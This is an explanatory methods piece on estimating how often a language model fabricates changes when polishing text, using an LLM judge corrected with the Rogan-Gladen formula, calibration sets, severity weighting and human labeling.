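The **sensitivity** of a judge ($se$) is the share of paragraphs with a fabricated change that it flags. Its **specificity** ($sp$) is the share of paragraphs without one that it passes. If $p$ is the true share of paragraphs with a fabricated change, the judge will flag a share

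$$q = se \times p + (1-sp)(1-p)$$

The first part is the fabrications it catches, and the second is its false alarms. Rearranging gives $q = (se+sp-1)\,p + (1-sp)$, and solving for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{q+sp-1}{se+sp-1}$$

This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, published in 1978 for medical screening tests. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive it the same way for model judges in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*.

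Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of 10,000 paragraphs. The corrected rate is $(0.06+0.97-1)/(0.80+0.97-1)$, or $0.03/0.77$, which is about 3.9%.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated change | 312 | 78 | 390 |
| No fabricated change | 288 | 9,322 | 9,610 |
| Total | 600 | 9,400 | 10,000 |

The judge is right about 97% of clean paragraphs, but there are so many of them that nearly half of its flags are false alarms. Its 288 false alarms exceed the 78 fabrications it misses, so it flags more fabrications than there are.

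The usual margin of error for the raw 6% would be about half a point either way, which excludes the true rate of 3.9%. With a million paragraphs, the margin would shrink to about a twentieth of a point, but the estimate would still be around 6%, just as far from the true rate.

The raw rate can also be too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the bias changes direction at a certain true rate, which is about 13% for this judge. Above that, missed fabrications outnumber false alarms, so the raw rate is too low. The same judge could therefore overstate how often a good model fabricates and understate how often a bad one does.

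No correction can recover the fabrication rate from a judge that flags fabricated and clean paragraphs equally often, perhaps because it responds only to awkward prose. In that case $se + sp = 1$, so the denominator is zero and the flags contain no information about fabrication.

### How well anyone knows the judge's accuracy

The correction needs values for sensitivity and specificity, which someone has to estimate by comparing the judge's verdicts with human labels. When fabricated changes are rare, a small error in the specificity estimate greatly affects the corrected rate. The corrected rates below assume that the judge flags 6% of paragraphs.

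| Sensitivity | Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.98 | 5.1% |
| 0.80 | 0.97 | 3.9% |
| 0.90 | 0.97 | 3.4% |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.94 | 0% |

Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, describe a medical case of the same problem. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening program for rare disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The disorder affects one baby in 250,000. If the test never gave false alarms, she certainly had it, but with a false-alarm rate of one in 13,000, the probability that she had it was about 5%. Lowering the test's sensitivity from 100% to 90% only reduced this probability to 4.5%.

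Lee and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in a corrected rate that includes uncertainty about the judge. In the symbols used here, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{se+sp-1}\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}+\frac{(1-p)^2\,sp(1-sp)}{m_0}+\frac{p^2\,se(1-se)}{m_1}}$$

The judge grades $n$ paragraphs in the main sample. People label a separate calibration set of $m_0$ clean paragraphs and $m_1$ with fabricated changes. The three terms under the root account for uncertainty in the flagged share, the specificity and the sensitivity. Multiplying the result by 1.96 gives the 95% margin.

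Suppose the calibration set has 200 clean paragraphs and 50 with fabrications. The corrected rate is then 3.9% plus or minus 3.1 points. Treating the judge's accuracy as certain would give a margin of only 0.6 points. Lee and colleagues also recommend a small-sample adjustment, which makes the interval here almost zero to 6.7%. So even after the judge has graded 10,000 paragraphs, the true rate could be negligible or higher than the raw 6%.

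About 93% of the variance comes from the specificity term, so labeling more clean paragraphs would reduce it most. Lee and colleagues suggest labeling a pilot set of about ten examples of each kind, then dividing the remaining labels according to the judge's errors. Their shortcut gives about six clean paragraphs for each fabricated one here, while minimizing the full formula gives about ten.

Caution about the judge can also produce a misleadingly low error rate. Suppose the judge flags none of 100 clean paragraphs. A careful researcher might use the rule of three and assume a false-alarm rate of 3%. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and 6% of paragraphs flagged, the corrected fabrication rate would be 3.9%, compared with 7.5% if there were no false alarms. Winkler and his colleagues warn of this problem with the newborn's test. With the rule of three's high estimate of false alarms, the probability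 that she had the disorder was 1.8%, compared with 5.3% under their own estimate. They recommend using the whole range of plausible values instead of the worst one.

With numbers like these, it may be better not to use the judge's rate at all. If people labeled 250 random paragraphs, the margin would be about 2.4 points, narrower than 3.1. Lee and colleagues compared seven model judges with human labels of which chatbot answers people preferred. None was accurate enough to beat an estimate based only on the same number of human labels, though GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier test. By their formula, if fabricated changes occur in 3.9% of paragraphs, a judge that is equally accurate on paragraphs with and without them has to be right about 97% of the time to be worth using in this way.

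A judge's accuracy can also differ between the models it grades. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had Mistral Large grade biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. Applying the same correction to both models widened that deficit to 33 points, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points.

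The correction made the result worse because the judge was much better at grading Qwen's answers than Gemma 3's. Fiedler measures a judge's quality by $se + sp - 1$, the denominator of the fraction, which was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma 3. Dividing by a number close to zero magnifies any error. Another method, PPI++, starts from the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to adjust them. It put Gemma 3 ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the real difference.

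These were exam answers, and the effect may be larger or smaller in revised text. It could easily occur there too, since a judge might readily spot one model's blunt inventions but miss another's subtle shifts of meaning. Fiedler advises researchers to report whether they corrected the rate, how they calibrated the judge, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with intervals. If the judge is poor or its accuracy differs much between models, they should weaken their claims instead of looking for the most favorable formula.

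Lee and colleagues assume that items are independent, and Fiedler lists dependent items among the cases left out. Paragraphs from the same document aren't independent, so the margins above are probably too narrow for real documents. One remedy is to draw whole documents at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, recalculate the rate, and do this thousands of times. The spread of the recalculated rates reflects the differences between documents.

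### Severity

Even an accurate error rate gives a deleted "may" the same weight as an invented experiment. Suppose model A makes four fabricated changes per 100 paragraphs, all minor, and model B makes one per 100, but half of B's are severe. Many authors would prefer A, even though B has the lower error rate.

When errors are weighted by severity, whether A or B scores better depends on the weights. If a severe change counts as five minor ones, A scores 4 and B scores 3, so B is better. If it counts as ten, B scores 5.5 and A is better. Reporting the rate for each level of severity is clearer and lets readers apply weights that suit their text, since a patient leaflet calls for different weights than a party invitation.

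Severe errors may also be too rare to measure with a random sample. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 paragraphs takes about 3,000 paragraphs with no severe errors. Case studies can be more useful here because researchers can look for bad cases. Flyvbjerg argues that extreme cases often reveal more about causes than typical ones. But a case chosen for its severity can't show that severe errors are common, and vivid examples probably make people overestimate how often such errors occur.

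### Other models, prompts and texts

An error rate describes one version of a model, with one prompt, on one kind of text. A larger sample of the same material makes the rate more precise but no more applicable to other models, prompts or kinds of text. A single case has the same limit. If an old model invented an experiment, that doesn't refute a claim that a new model never does. A suspected cause of errors may still apply to newer models. For example, any model that receives only one paragraph can only guess at what the rest of the document contains, although a newer model may be less likely to add those guesses to the text.

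Researchers can make an error rate more useful by breaking it down by type of paragraph. Suppose a model makes fabricated changes in 6% of paragraphs about methods and 1% of all others. In a study where 20% of the paragraphs are about methods, the overall rate is 2%. If 80% of a user's paragraphs are about methods, the rate for that user would be 5%, but the user couldn't work that out from the overall rate alone.

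The judge's accuracy may also differ from one set of texts to another. In Fiedler's tests, another judge, Gemma 4 31B, had a quality of 0.64 on Gemma 3's math answers and 0.18 on its biology answers. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction still works if errors are more common in the calibration set than in the main sample. Researchers can therefore add fabrications to the calibration set so that they have enough to measure sensitivity. But the judge has to catch the same share of fabrications in both sets.

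A judge could easily catch planted errors more often than real ones, which would make the corrected error rate too low. Suppose researchers plant obvious inventions and the judge catches 95% of them. In the real revisions, 5% of paragraphs have fabricated changes, but most of these changes are lost qualifiers, and the judge catches only 40% of the affected paragraphs. With a specificity of 0.97, it flags 4.85% of all paragraphs. Correcting that figure with the 95% sensitivity measured on planted errors gives an estimate of 2.0%, less than half the true rate.

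### A study that uses both

Suppose researchers want to know how often a current model makes fabricated changes when asked to polish research manuscripts. They could begin with a pilot of ten manuscripts. Each manuscript's authors and an outside reader compare every revised paragraph with the original, without a checklist, and write down each claim that lacks support. They then sort these claims into types, with a rule and an example for each, and define what counts as severe. The pilot is meant to find types nobody expected, such as equations that belong three pages later, before the labeling begins, and its results shouldn't count toward the error rate.

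For the main study, the researchers draw 500 other manuscripts at random from a stated collection. The model revises each one in full, and the researchers pick 20 paragraphs at random from each, for a total of 10,000. A model judge flags 600 of them and passes 9,400.

Two people then label 300 random paragraphs from the flagged group and 700 from the passed group. They work independently, don't know what the judge decided, and settle their disagreements afterward. Suppose they find fabricated changes in 156 of the flagged paragraphs and six of the passed ones. Scaling up to the full groups gives an estimated $600 \times 156/300 = 312$ flagged paragraphs with fabricated changes and $9{,}400 \times 6/700 \approx 81$ passed ones. The total is about 393, or 3.9% of all paragraphs.

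Based on the same labels, the judge's sensitivity is about 0.79 and its specificity is 0.97, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gives the same 3.9%. If paragraphs were independent, the margin of error would be about 0.7 points, compared with about 1.2 points if the two people had read 1,000 random paragraphs without the judge. The judge can therefore help human readers by showing them where to look, even though it is too inaccurate to replace them. The researchers would then check the margin by resampling whole manuscripts.

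The six fabrications in the passed group affect the estimate heavily because each one represents about 13 paragraphs. If the two readers overlooked another two in that group, the corrected estimate would be almost 0.3 points higher. Their separate labels can be used to estimate roughly how many fabrications they miss. Suppose that among the flagged paragraphs one reader found 138 fabrications, the other found 141, and 123 were on both lists, so that together they found 156. If their misses are unrelated, the estimated total is $138 \times 141/123$, or about 158, which means they missed about two. Both readers are likely to miss the subtlest changes, so two is best treated as a minimum.

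Next, the researchers return to close reading, and read the severe cases and the manuscripts with the most flags in full. Hertog's *Taking Causal Heterogeneity Seriously* supports this choice for testing a suspected cause. Statistics from a large sample can't reliably show how strong an effect was in an individual case, and Hertog recommends reading cases whose outcomes were stronger than the statistics predicted. For example, if the researchers suspect that missing context leads to inventions, they should look at manuscripts with far more inventions than expected for their length and subject.

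They should also read the fabrications that the judge passed. If all six are lost qualifiers, the judge probably tends to miss that type of error, and they shouldn't rely on its verdicts to decide which types are common.

Researchers can have the model revise the worst paragraphs again, perhaps 100 times each with the same prompt. If a paragraph produces an invented result in 40 of the 100 runs, they can look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the invented result never recurs, rewriting the prompt to prevent it may do little good.
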